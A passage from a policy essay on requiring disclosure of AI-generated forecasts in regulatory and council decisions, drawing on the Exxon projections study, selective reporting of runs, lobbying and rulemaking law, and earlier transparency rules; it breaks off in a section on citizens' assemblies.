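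The idea of requiring people to document their forecasting models is much older than AI forecasters. Barker (1986), in *Taking a Byte Out of Abusive Agency Discretion*, drafted such a rule for American federal agencies and anyone who appears before them. Some economic models of the time had 1,600 equations, and the chairman of one large forecasting company said its forecasts were 60% model and 40% judgement. Nobody could check such a model from its results alone, so Barker wanted critics to have its assumptions, method and data. He describes a model of natural-gas drilling that left out the cost of drilling. It predicted more exploratory wells in one year than companies had drilled since 1940, and the case reached a federal appeals court before anybody recognised the mistake.

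An AI forecaster is harder to check, because it has no list of equations for a critic to read. Residents would learn very little from the model's name. They would learn more from the instructions the developer gave it, the pages it retrieved and its written reasoning, and most from running it themselves with different inputs. Barker recommends that experts "insult" a model by giving it an absurd value, such as an interest rate of 150%, to see whether its makers have restricted the results. Residents could tell the developer's forecaster that the data centres will use three times as much power as the whole region does now. If the forecast of bills barely changes, they should not trust it.

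### What Exxon's scientists predicted

A company can fully document one favorable forecast and withhold the unfavorable ones. Exxon is the best-studied case of a company whose own forecasts contradicted its public claims. The case is evidence about AI forecasting only by analogy, since Exxon's forecasts came from scientists using physical climate models.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by the company's scientists. It found 16 projections of future temperature, in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues.

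Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the warming observed up to 2019, measured both per decade and relative to the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap. The second measure avoids penalizing scientists who understood the climate but misjudged future emissions. A projection counted as accurate if it did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, from the observed trend. Ten of the 16 projections passed on warming per decade, and 12 passed after the adjustment for emissions. When the researchers counted each graph or table once, instead of counting every emissions scenario, 10 of 12 passed on the first measure and 9 of 12 on the second. They therefore report that 63–83% of the projections were accurate.

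This test is lenient towards projections with wide error bars, but other measures give similar results. The company's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 academic and government projections from roughly the same period. Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than predicting no warming. The company's 16 projections averaged 67%, those from its own models averaged 72–75%, and the academic and government ones averaged 69%.

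The company's leaders described climate models very differently in public. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, called them "completely unproven". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models weren't good enough to show how the climate would differ between carbon dioxide levels of 450 and 600 parts per million. A 1982 Exxon projection, in a briefing marked as proprietary, implied a difference of 1.3°C.

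ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. Scientific American's *Exxon’s Own Models Predicted Global Warming* reports that company spokesman Todd Spitler said ExxonMobil's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that it had made more than 50 peer-reviewed publications available to the public. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that critics had recast "well-intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign.

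Spitler has a point about secrecy, because five of the 12 documents with projections were published papers. One of them contained the projection with the highest skill score for warming per decade, 99%, and a diligent official could have found it in 1985. But officials seldom read a company's past papers before a meeting, and the published papers don't explain why its chief executives dismissed models that its own scientists were using successfully. A full-record duty would have required the company to attach its projections whenever it told a government that such projections were impossible.

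The duty would still not have covered much of what Supran and colleagues object to, because it would apply only to submissions to government. Tillerson called climate models "not competent" at a shareholders' meeting, and Raymond made some of his claims in a television interview.

A full-record duty might also discourage companies from making forecasts at all. Ed Garvey, who worked on climate research at Exxon in the late 1970s, told Scientific American that the company didn't try to steer his team's work. If Exxon's lawyers had expected to hand every projection to the government, they might have advised against hiring the team, and the public would have lost its published papers as well. This risk is serious for research into harms that fall on other people, because a company can often operate without knowing about them. The risk is smaller for electricity prices, which a developer has to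 forecast to plan its own business.

### The lowest of 20 runs

AI forecasters make selective reporting cheap. Suppose that the developer asks one how much household bills will rise by 2030 if the region doesn't adopt a cap. It asks repeatedly, changing the wording, the model or the assumed number of data centres. The answers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the runs are independent. On average, the lowest of n runs will be

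8% − 2 × m(n)

where m(n) is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the mean and the lowest of n results. For 20 runs m(n) is about 1.87, which gives a lowest result of about 4.3%.

| Number of runs | Cost at $8 each | Lowest result, on average | Highest result, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 5 | $40 | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| 20 | $160 | 4.3% | 11.7% |
| 100 | $800 | 3.0% | 13.0% |

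The developer can submit the 4.3% with its model, sources and sponsor, and everything in the documentation will be true. It needs only $160 to do this, and doesn't have to improve its proposal or tamper with the forecaster.

Residents who oppose the project can do the same in the other direction. If they also make 20 runs, they can submit 11.7%, and a councillor who splits the difference will arrive at 8%. But if the developer pays for 100 runs and the residents for five, the midpoint falls to about 6.7%. A councillor who treats both sides equally will therefore arrive at an estimate that favours whichever side bought more runs.

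People did this long before language models. Barker describes a 1971 dispute over electricity rates in which an expert started with 50 explanatory variables, picked the seven that fitted the data best, and built his theory around them. The results were statistically significant but didn't accurately describe the costs the regulator was interested in. Barker therefore treats a large number of runs as a warning sign that somebody has fitted the model to a conclusion.

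### Registering the question and logging the runs

A public register would expose much of this. Before running any model, the developer would file the exact question, the date and data that will settle it, and the models it planned to use. The model provider would log every run on that question with its time, settings and result, and the developer would submit the log with its forecast.

A councillor with all 20 results could average them and get a figure close to 8%, with a standard error of 2 ÷ √20, or about 0.45 points. The number of runs would be useful even without the results, because anyone who knew the usual spread could see that 4.3% is about what the lowest of 20 runs should be. Some runs will contain honest mistakes, such as a wrong date, so the developer should be allowed to mark a run as faulty and explain why, but not to delete it.

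The obvious way to evade the register is to run the trials elsewhere. The developer could use a second account, ask a consultant, or download an open model and run it on its own computers, where no provider keeps a log. Once it found a combination of wording, model and assumptions that gave 4.3%, it could register the question and make a single official run.

A register protects residents much better from lucky runs than from convenient assumptions, so whether this works depends on why the results vary. If they vary only by chance, the official run will give 8% on average and the developer will have wasted its $160. If they vary only because of the developer's choices, the official run will give 4.3% again. If chance and choices each account for half the variance, the official run will average about 6.1%.

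To deal with the assumptions, the region could run the registered question itself, with its own wording and its own estimate of how many data centres will open. It could also require a named executive to certify that the log includes every run by employees, consultants and affiliates. Auditors could compare the log with invoices, since a bill for $160 suggests 20 runs at $8 each. They would probably still miss runs of an open model on a private computer unless an employee reported them. A disclosure duty may achieve very little if nobody enforces it. Nou and Stiglitz (2016), in *Strategic Rulemaking Disclosure*, found that about 70% of the rules American federal agencies proposed between 1983 and 2014 had not appeared beforehand in the agenda where agencies are supposed to announce them.

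### A disclosure form

A workable form could fit on two pages, with the log attached. For the forecast about bills, an honest developer might enter the following invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How much higher will the average household electricity bill be in 2030 than today, after inflation, if the region adopts no cap? |
| Deadline | 31 March 2031, using the utility's published average for 2030 |
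| Probability or range | 8%, with an 80% chance that the rise is between 2% and 14% |
| Kind of forecast | Conditional on no cap; not an estimate of the cap's effect |
| Model and version | Provider, model name, release date and settings |
| Inputs | Instructions, documents supplied and pages retrieved; a summary of any confidential data |
| Number of runs | 20 between 3 and 12 May; lowest 4.3%, highest 11.7%, mean 8.0% |
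| Sponsor | The developer, through a consultant whose fee does not depend on the vote |
| Past record | Brier score of 0.19 on 140 yes-or-no questions, none longer than a year |

Software could fill in most of this. The line about the kind of forecast is there because a conditional forecast can make a helpful cap look harmful, as in the earlier leaflet example. The range is wider than the spread of the runs because all 20 runs can share a mistake. The councillors would learn from the past record that nobody has tested this version on anything like a forecast for 2030.

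Information about sponsors is useful even when the research is good. Supran and colleagues had funding from the Rockefeller Family Fund and Harvard. Their paper also discloses that Oreskes did 3.5 hours of paid consulting in 2017 for a law firm that represents opponents of the oil companies, and that the firm played no part in the study. These ties don't make the temperature comparisons wrong, but readers who know about them can take them into account. Residents should have the same information about the developer's consultant.

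The lobbying-model duty needs only a few extra lines in a lobbyist's regular report. The lobbyist would name the prediction service, the officials or bodies it made predictions about, and the types of data it used, and would state whether they used the predictions to choose whom to meet or what to tell them. The lobbyist would not have to publish the predictions. Publishing a 55% chance that a councillor will vote for the cap would mostly help other lobbyists, who would learn for free that she was worth lobbying.

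The duty would let that councillor find out that a model had selected the moving story in her inbox. It would also be hard to define, because lobbyists have always guessed how politicians will vote, and even a spreadsheet of past votes is a simple model. A sensible rule might cover only software that predicts how named officials will behave, when it is used for a paid campaign. That would include vote-prediction services such as FiscalNote's, and the kidney charity's predictions about which legislator will respond to which family. Nobody has tested whether officials would act differently if they knew a model had been used.

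### What the law requires now

No jurisdiction appears to have a law that specifically requires companies or lobbyists to disclose AI forecasts. The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to label AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and taken editorial responsibility for it. Such a label doesn't show a forecast's assumptions or how many times the model was run.

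American lobbying law is mostly about who contacts whom. According to a PolicyRisk summary updated in September 2026, registered lobbyists must report each quarter the client, the specific issues, the chambers and agencies they contacted, the employees who lobbied and any foreign interest. Lobbying firms must also estimate their income from the client. The list doesn't include forecasts, so a lobbyist could show the same forecast to forty members of Congress and report only a bill number. The federal law also doesn't cover lobbying of a regional council, which falls under state or local rules.

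The EU's Transparency Register has much the same gap. Organisations that lobby the EU institutions report their interests, their clients, the proposals they follow and an estimate of their spending, but they don't have to file the forecasts they show to officials.

American rulemaking law requires more disclosure, but mainly from the government. A federal agency that proposes a rule generally has to let the public comment, and courts have required agencies to disclose the important data behind their proposals. Barker describes a 1973 case in which a court sent pollution limits for cement plants back to the Environmental Protection Agency because the agency hadn't adequately disclosed its test results. In 2008 another court faulted the Federal Communications Commission for blacking out parts of its own staff's studies of interference from broadband over power lines. A company that comments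 on a proposed rule usually has no such duty. It can submit a forecast without the data behind it, and the agency will add the forecast to the public file, though it may not believe it.

A few regulators are stricter with companies. An FCC rule, reproduced by FindLaw, covers econometric studies offered in evidence at hearings about common carriers, such as telephone companies. Anyone who offers such a study must describe the model completely, give reasons for each assumption and explain how changing the assumptions would affect the results. They must also keep a record of any alternative models or variables they tried and make it available on request. This is very nearly a full-record duty, and it was already in force when Barker wrote. His own draft went slightly further and asked for a description of studies that a party had considered but never completed.

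The FCC's rule also covers studies that aren't statistical, so it might well apply to an AI forecast. The company would have to state the facts and judgements behind each conclusion and the relative weight it gave to each factor. An AI forecaster can write such a statement on request, but it may not describe how the system reached its forecast.

The American postal regulator comes closest to requiring disclosure of forecasts themselves. *Documentation of demand elasticities and volume forecasts*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the Postal Service to provide its forecast of mail volume and the model behind it by 20 January each year. Under the regulator's hearing rules, published on eCFR, anyone who relies on a statistical study must describe its assumptions and supply the data and program files needed to replicate it. An equivalent rule for electricity would require the utility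 to file its forecast of data-centre demand every year, whether or not anyone was arguing about a cap.

Securities law does more to protect companies' forecasts than to require them. A 1995 American law shields listed companies from many investor lawsuits over predictions that turn out wrong, if the companies label the predictions as forward-looking and give meaningful warnings about what could make them wrong. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted stricter rules for companies that go public by merging with a listed shell company. These companies must disclose who prepared any projections they use and the main assumptions behind them. Such rules are written for investors, and residents who own no shares benefit only incidentally.

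Investors may not gain much either when a company has two sets of figures. University of Notre Dame's *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* mentions that Exxon won a case that went to trial in New York in 2019. The state had accused the company of telling investors it assumed one future cost of climate regulation while using lower figures in some internal planning. The judge decided that the state had not proved this misled a reasonable investor. A full-record duty would require the company to produce both figures even without proof that anyone was misled.

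### Trade secrets and legal privilege

Companies will object that disclosure gives away their secrets. This is a weak reason to withhold the model's name, since a developer that rents an AI forecaster for $8 reveals nothing valuable by naming it. It is a stronger reason to withhold data, because the utility's list of connection requests includes customers' plans, and a rival developer would want to know which sites are still available.

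The law can protect such data without hiding the forecast. The utility could publish totals by year and by how firm the requests are, and give the full list to the regulator and an independent expert who has promised confidentiality. The expert could then report whether the totals fairly summarize the list. Barker's draft similarly exempts anything the Freedom of Information Act protects, but such a broad exemption encourages companies to mark everything confidential.

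American courts have ruled both ways on whether a government may publish information that companies submit to it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company had no reasonable expectation of secrecy for pesticide data it submitted when the law already allowed the government to disclose the data. A region that announced its disclosure rules in advance could rely on this ruling. But in 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that could have made public the ingredients of each brand of cigarette, because disclosure would have taken the manufacturers' property without compensation. A rule requiring companies to disclose assumptions and run logs would be legally safer than one requiring their entire datasets.

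Legal privilege could create a bigger loophole. The developer's lawyers could commission 20 forecasts, send the council the most favorable one and claim that the rest are confidential legal work. American federal courts allow something similar in lawsuits, where parties usually don't have to disclose their expert witnesses' draft reports or the opinions of experts they consult but don't call to testify.

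In court, though, the other side has its own experts and can cross-examine the witness, which residents at a council meeting usually can't. Privilege also protects what clients and lawyers say to each other, but not the underlying facts, under *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). A legislature could exempt forecasts about the outcome of a lawsuit and require all others to go in the log, no matter who ordered them. Lawyers would certainly contest where the line falls, but the developer could avoid the argument by not submitting a forecast.

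### Free speech and the right to petition

The First Amendment protects speech and petitioning the government, including lobbying. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made lobbyists disclose who paid them and how much, after reading it to cover only direct contact with Congress. The documentation duty similarly applies to people who choose to give officials a forecast, and it leaves them free to argue whatever they like.

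The other two duties are legally riskier because they cover material that a company never gave to the government. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protected a California referendum campaign from having to give its internal strategy messages to its opponents in a lawsuit. A lobbyist could make the same argument about a model that predicts councillors' votes. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities tell the state who their largest donors were, because the state collected far more names than it needed. A legislature would therefore have to explain why it needs each item on the form. It could fairly easily defend asking for the number of runs, since a forecast picked from 20 runs is misleading unless readers know how many there were, but it would have more trouble defending a demand for every prediction a lobbyist has ever made about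 a politician.

Small groups need protection too. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman who handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A resident who asks a chatbot about her electricity bill and quotes the answer in a letter shouldn't have to file anything. Federal lobbying law already exempts small operations. Under the January 2025 thresholds in the Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements*, an organisation with its own lobbyists need not register if it spends no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. A forecasting rule should also base its threshold on total lobbying spending, because one based on the price of the forecast would exempt a billion-dollar developer whose forecast cost $8.

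A council also shouldn't refuse to read a submission because the form is missing, since that would punish people for petitioning. It could accept the forecast and print "no record of runs supplied" beside it. The developer could still present its 4.3%, but residents could ask at the meeting how many other answers it had received.

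## What have earlier disclosure rules achieved?

Earlier disclosure rules have mostly helped people who had the money or expertise to use the information. American agencies have published analyses of their largest regulations for decades, and industry lawyers and judges make good use of them. Community groups have gained much less. Critics also accuse some supporters of transparency of really wanting weaker regulation. Most of this evidence applies to AI forecasts only by analogy, because economists and scientists produced the analyses. But an agency's estimate of a regulation's effects resembles an AI forecast of what a cap would do to household bills, because both are causal forecasts that outsiders struggle to check.

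### What agencies publish

Since 1981, American presidents have required most federal agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of their most important regulations. Official guidance also encourages agencies to post the supporting documents online, so that a qualified outsider can follow the analysis. Cecot and Hahn (2020) checked how well agencies did this between October 2015 and September 2018.

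Executive agencies, which answer to the president, produced 167 analyses of major regulations in that period, but only 37 put a dollar value on at least some costs and some benefits. Cecot and Hahn scored these 37 and 13 more from independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. Two reviewers answered mostly yes-or-no questions about the documents, then checked each other's answers. The scores therefore show whether an analysis names its models, for example, but not whether those models are any good.

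| What the reviewers looked for | Executive agencies |
|---|---|
| Analysis published no later than the proposed regulation | 84% |
| Some models, spreadsheets or data in the public file | 56% |
| Opening summary relates the analysis to the agency's decision | 46% |
| Link to at least one model, where the analysis discusses models | 46% |
| Links to every model, where the analysis discusses models | 5% or none |
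| Citation every time the analysis discusses data | 11% |

The article reports both that 5% of the analyses linked to every model and that none did, a difference of about one analysis. The sample left out most analyses without dollar values, so those it included were the better ones. The independent agencies did worse, and none of their 13 analyses appeared as a separate document.

The Department of Energy's analysis of efficiency standards for commercial furnaces scored highest. The department posted the analysis, with every model and spreadsheet, two weeks before the proposed regulation. The Department of Justice scored lowest among executive agencies, for its analysis of a regulation about who may dispense drugs for opioid addiction. It posted the analysis a few days after the final regulation, in which it admitted that it would have had to issue the regulation regardless of the results.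 A region could do much the same by commissioning a forecast of bills after councillors had privately agreed on the cap.

Litigation may give agencies a reason to be vague about how they use their analyses. In *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk*, Carrigan, Ellig and Xie studied 126 regulations that agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013. Courts later overturned at least part of 23 of them. Better analyses were associated with fewer defeats, but only where the agency had explained how the analysis affected its decision. If the analysis was poor, explaining its role seemed to increase the risk of defeat, perhaps because the explanation encouraged judges to read the analysis. The result is only suggestive because there were so few defeats. Agencies that analyse carefully may also draft carefully, which could explain some of the association.

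The White House now checks these analyses more quickly. An October 2025 memo cut the time for reviewing some proposals to remove regulations from 90 days to 28, or 14 if officials consider the existing regulation unlawful, according to *The Peak of Trump’s Fact-Free Vendetta Against Regulation* (2025), a critic's opinion piece on Yahoo News. The Cato Institute generally favours deregulation, but its *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* also describes the change in cost-benefit review as substantial, and says the older analyses gave outsiders a structure for their criticism.

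### Information capture

Publishing more material can also make it harder for outsiders to take part. The law professor Wendy Wagner called this "information capture" in a 2010 article in the Duke Law Journal. In her account, companies can gain control by supplying more technical information than anyone else can process, without winning over officials with gifts or the promise of a job, as in older accounts of capture.

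American administrative law encourages this. An agency must consider every significant comment on a proposed regulation, and a court may overturn the regulation if it doesn't. Anyone who fails to raise an objection during the comment period usually loses the right to raise it in court. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to file every objection they can think of, with studies attached. The agency can't refuse these filings or charge for the extra pages, and its staff have to work through them all. Even if everything filed is truthful, a small environmental group can't keep up, so it stops participating, and the agency ends up negotiating with whoever is left.

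A disclosure duty for forecasts could have the same effect. The AI forecast about colds described earlier came with 212 sources. If the developer logged 20 forecasts of household bills, each with as many sources, it could send residents up to 4,240 documents and comply fully with the law.

In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters looked for signs of this imbalance in 90 regulations that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009 to limit toxic air pollution from industries such as boat manufacturing. They counted the contacts in the EPA's public files and classified the changes the agency made after receiving comments.

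| Average per regulation | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the EPA published a proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Formal comments on the proposal | 35 | 2.4 |

Before the EPA proposed a regulation, industry had about 120 informal contacts with the agency for every one by a public interest group, based on the article's averages. (The article itself gives a ratio of 170 or more, which doesn't match those averages.) Industry commented on every regulation and filed 81% of all comments, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half and filed 4%. The EPA then made significant changes, 83% of which weakened the regulation. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a regulation and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

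This pattern is consistent with information capture, but there are other possible explanations. The EPA may have proposed stricter limits than it wanted because it expected to give ground. Public interest groups may have asked for bigger changes than industry did. The number of industry comments on a regulation correlated with the number of changes that weakened it (0.56), but a badly drafted proposal would attract more comments and also need more corrections. The researchers counted changes without measuring their importance, and their coders often disagreed about which changes favoured public interest groups. An earlier study of 40 regulations from four agencies found a smaller imbalance, with business filing 57% of the comments.

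The EPA recorded the early contacts even though the law didn't require it to, and without those records nobody could have measured the imbalance. But the research appeared years later, too late to help the groups that had missed the meetings. A region that wants disclosure to help residents would have to publish records of its meetings with the developer while the decision is still open.

### The EPA's science transparency rule

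In April 2018, Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, proposed that the agency base its major regulations on studies whose data were public enough for others to check. A bill with a similar aim, the HONEST Act, had passed the House of Representatives in 2017 but not the Senate.

Supporters included Lamar Smith, the Republican who chaired the House science committee, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. They argued that companies spend billions complying with regulations, so they should be able to examine the evidence behind those rules. They also pointed out that researchers in several fields had failed to reproduce well-known results. These are good reasons for wanting data, and residents could say the same about a forecast used to set their electricity bills.

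Critics replied that the proposal would exclude sound research because researchers had promised patients confidentiality. Their main example was the Six Cities study of 1993, which followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, the researchers found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The study became one of the main reasons for limiting fine particles, tiny airborne specks that come partly from burning fuel. The researchers couldn't publish the data because participants had supplied their medical records in confidence.

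Estimates of a regulation's benefits depend heavily on the study used. In the Energy Department's furnace analysis, the benefit of avoiding a ton of particles was nearly two and a half times as large with the Six Cities study as with a larger American Cancer Society study. Both studies relied on confidential data, and excluding them would have removed much of the case for stricter limits, however good the research was. Critics therefore suspected that the real aim was to weaken regulation.

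Disclosure would also have been expensive. *Transparency in Agency Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Cecot and Hahn, 2019) cites estimates of $46 million and $250 million a year for the EPA to make the underlying data available. The larger figure comes from the Congressional Budget Office's assessment of a 2015 bill.

The EPA's 2018 proposal concentrated on studies of how harm varies with the dose of a pollutant. In March 2020, the agency widened it to cover other kinds of data and models. The final rule of January 2021 was narrower. It required the EPA to give more weight to dose studies with public data, and let the agency's head make exceptions. Its stated purpose was to make the science the agency uses more transparent, according to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 160*.

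The rule lasted less than a month. The EPA had classified it as an internal procedure, which let it take effect immediately, two weeks before President Biden took office. Environmental groups sued, and a federal judge in Montana decided that the rule was more than a procedure because it governed which science counts. He struck it down on 1 February, after the new administration agreed that it had lost its legal basis. The court did not decide whether the rule would have improved the EPA's science.

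Independent researchers had already been able to check a study's data without the data being published. In the late 1990s, the Six Cities researchers gave their data in confidence to a team chosen by the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the motor industry jointly fund. The team reanalysed the data and largely confirmed the results in 2000. Cecot and Hahn recommend that agencies post their own models and inputs, which costs little, but consider it premature to demand all the data behind every study the agencies cite.

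### "Gold standard science"

President Trump returned to the subject on 23 May 2025 with an executive order called *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It requires all federal agencies, where the law allows, to publish the data, analyses and models, including any source code, behind scientific information likely to affect important policies. An agency needs written approval from its head to withhold a model as part of its private deliberations. Models that help agencies choose whom to inspect or prosecute are exempt. The order also discourages agencies from relying on very unlikely worst-case assumptions.

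The White House justified the order by arguing that irreproducible research had damaged public trust, and that agencies had treated extreme scenarios, including one for greenhouse-gas emissions, as if they were likely. Much of the order repeats what advocates of open science have wanted for years, but thousands of scientists signed a letter against it, mainly because of how it is enforced. A political appointee in each agency oversees complaints and can refer staff for discipline. An official could use this power to punish careless work, or to suppress an inconvenient forecast for failing to discuss some minor uncertainty.

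The White House issued guidance that June, and agencies began publishing their plans in August. There seems to be no count like Cecot and Hahn's to show whether agencies have released more models since then. In *Engaging Economics Researchers to Improve Regulatory Analysis*, Shrader and Mechanick (2026) expect cuts to staff, data and budgets to make good analysis harder. That effect could easily outweigh any gain from the order.

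An early case showed how useful disclosure can be when checking is easy. The day before Trump signed the order, the White House released a report on children's health. Within a week, journalists at NOTUS found that some of the studies it cited didn't exist. The White House blamed formatting errors and corrected the report. Reporters could find these mistakes without a model or a statistician, by looking up each reference and asking its supposed author about it.

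Agencies can also avoid scrutiny by no longer producing a number. In January 2026 the EPA announced that it would stop putting dollar values on certain health effects of air pollution, according to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026). The agency argued that its earlier figures implied more precision than the science supported. That may be a fair criticism of a single figure, but a wide range would have addressed it and still given outsiders an estimate to challenge. The EPA still puts dollar values on the costs to industry, so the published comparison will tend to favour weaker limits.

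### Do readers discount sponsored evidence?

Disclosing a sponsor helps only if readers respond sensibly. The best experiments on this come from medicine and psychology, so they too apply to AI forecasting only by analogy.

Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) asked 269 American doctors to read summaries of invented drug trials that varied in rigor and in who had paid for them. The odds that doctors would prescribe the drug were about half as high when the sponsor was a drug company as when it was the National Institutes of Health. The doctors marked down rigorous company-funded trials as much as weak ones. Local residents who reacted like this would discount a developer's forecast even if it were the best one available.

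Disclosure can also affect how the sponsor behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, using advice from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than when the incentive was kept secret.

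Outside the laboratory, Kanter and colleagues (2019) found that after the American government began publishing drug companies' payments to doctors, patients trusted their own doctors less, whether or not those doctors had taken money. If disclosure similarly made people distrust all forecasts, it would help a developer whose opponents had the better one.

Guidance may tell officials to ignore who sponsored a study. Federal guidance presumes that peer-reviewed research is objective unless someone shows otherwise. According to Shrader and Mechanick, nearly all the peer-reviewed papers on tobacco or nicotine in one toxicology journal between 2013 and 2015 had authors with industry ties, and most reached conclusions favorable to the industry. An official could cite all of these papers and still comply with the guidance.

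These results suggest that readers need to know how large a correction to make. A councillor who knows the sponsor's name has a reason to distrust the developer's 4.3%, but she can't tell whether to add one percentage point or ten. A log of the developer's runs would help her decide.

### Cheap to write and cheap to read

AI has made public comments much easier to produce. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model, far less capable than today's, to write 1,001 comments on a plan to change Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance. They made up more than half of the comments the government received. People who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the government what he had done and withdrew the comments.

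People faked public comments on a large scale without language models. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the net neutrality repeal were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies generated about 8.5 million of them, and one college student submitted 7.7 million on the other side. Agencies are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count comments, so a million copies of one letter should have little effect. AI can also write a thousand different technical objections, which are a much bigger problem.

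An AI system can also read the comments. Suppose a proposal attracts 39 comments, the average in Wagner and colleagues, and each is 50 pages long. A person who reads 20 pages an hour at $60 an hour would need about 98 hours, at a cost of roughly $5,900. An AI system could read everything for a few dollars and pick out the ten claims that matter most. If a person then spent two hours checking each claim, the total cost would be about $1,200.

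| What industry files | Cost if a person reads it all | Cost with AI reading and human checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,950 pages, ten important claims | $5,900 | $1,200 |
| 19,500 pages, the same ten claims | $58,500 | $1,200 |
| 19,500 pages, 100 important claims | $58,500 | $12,000 |

On these invented figures, AI protects residents very well against padding and less well against many serious claims. The ratio might be worse in practice, since a company can take seconds to produce a plausible claim that an engineer needs two days to disprove. AI systems can also miss the one important claim in a long filing, and residents might not find out.

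Small groups may gain more if AI makes comments cheaper to write. A group that had the money to comment on only half of the EPA's regulations could now comment on all of them. An AI-drafted comment that stated each objection specifically could also preserve the group's right to raise those objections in court. The group would still need money to sue, and someone would have to make sure that the comment was true.

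Residents can't use AI to find out what was said in the 84 informal contacts that took place before the public saw a proposal, because a language model can't summarise a meeting that nobody recorded. If written comments lose value because everybody can produce good ones, private meetings may matter even more.

### When disclosure has helped outsiders

Disclosure has worked better where agencies publish in a standard form. Cecot and Hahn rated all of the Energy Department's efficiency analyses well, and readers who had learned to use one of its spreadsheets could probably use the next. But an agency can complete the form and still produce a weak analysis. New Zealand's cabinet requires an impact statement for most proposed legislation, and the Ministry for Regulation's *Review shows room for improvement in the regulatory impact analysis system* (2025) found that most portfolios were meeting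 the requirement but that quality could improve.

Somebody also has to be paid to read the material. Within the British government, the Regulatory Policy Committee rates departments' impact assessments as fit for purpose or not, and separately grades parts such as the cost-benefit analysis (RPC, 2025). In California, outside groups that take part in the utility commission's cases can recover their costs, including experts' fees, if they contribute substantially to the decision and couldn't otherwise have afforded to take part. The utility pays them and passes the cost on to its customers.

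The Californian scheme is the closest precedent for a dispute about household bills and data centres. Its main weakness is that groups are paid only after the decision, so they need enough money to get through the case. The EPA solved this problem for communities near toxic waste sites with grants of up to $50,000, which they can use to hire an independent adviser while the clean-up plans are still being made. A $50,000 grant would pay for more than 800 hours of checking at $60 an hour.

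Penalties give agencies a reason to take disclosure seriously. In 2007 a federal appeals court threw out parts of a regulation that let truck drivers spend longer at the wheel, because the agency hadn't given the public a chance to comment on how its model of crash risk worked. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which is promoting its own work, argues that British courts also look more at how a decision was made than at what was decided, so well-scrutinised evidence can help a policy survive a challenge (RPC 2026).

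Court review hasn't consistently favoured industry. Carrigan and colleagues cite a review of major American cases about agencies' economic analysis. Of the decisions that struck down an agency action, 56% suggested that the agency had regulated too little. But a court can act only if somebody sues, and few tenants' groups can afford to.

Penalties also have to reach whoever benefits. New York collected more than $4 million from three marketing companies that had supplied fake net neutrality comments. The broadband companies that funded the comment campaign paid nothing, because the attorney general found no evidence that they knew about the fraud.

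## How can forecasts be used in a citizens' assembly?

A citizens' assembly is probably the best setting for giving the public AI forecasts, because its members have days to question them and staff who can look for answers. The danger is that seeing forecasts too early will influence what members care about before they have worked it out for themselves. No assembly appears to have used an AI forecaster so far, so the evidence is by analogy, from assemblies that used ordinary projections and from experiments on how people respond to forecasts and to machine advice.

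### How an assembly runs

The organisers write to thousands of randomly chosen households. They then hold a second lottery among the people who reply, arranged so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education, neighbourhood and sometimes opinion on the issue. People who dislike politics still tend not to reply, though offering payment and childcare helps.

Members then enter a learning phase, in which they hear from and question experts, campaigners and people the issue affects. Next they deliberate in small groups, with a facilitator who keeps the loudest person from taking over. Finally they draft recommendations and vote on them, and whoever commissioned the assembly is supposed to reply.

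The average citizens' assembly has 85 members and meets on nine days over 17 weeks, according to the Institute for Government. It costs about £758,000, compared with about £84,000 for a citizens' jury, which is smaller and shorter, although many organisers didn't report their costs. More than 1,000 assemblies, juries and similar forums have been held so far, according to *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026).

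An assembly could use forecasts at any point after its members are chosen by lottery. In the learning phase, forecasts could show what is likely to happen if nothing changes. During deliberation, they could help members compare the options. Members could also use forecasts to test a draft recommendation before they vote on it, and check years later whether events went as expected. The first use is the riskiest, because members who see a forecast about average bills on the first morning may spend the whole assembly discussing average bills.

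### An assembly on data-centre connections

Suppose the region asks a 60-member assembly whether to cap new power connections for data centres. On the first weekend, members say what they care about without seeing any forecasts, and the staff try to turn each concern into a question with a checkable answer.

| What a member says | Question for the forecasters | What the question leaves out |
|---|---|---|
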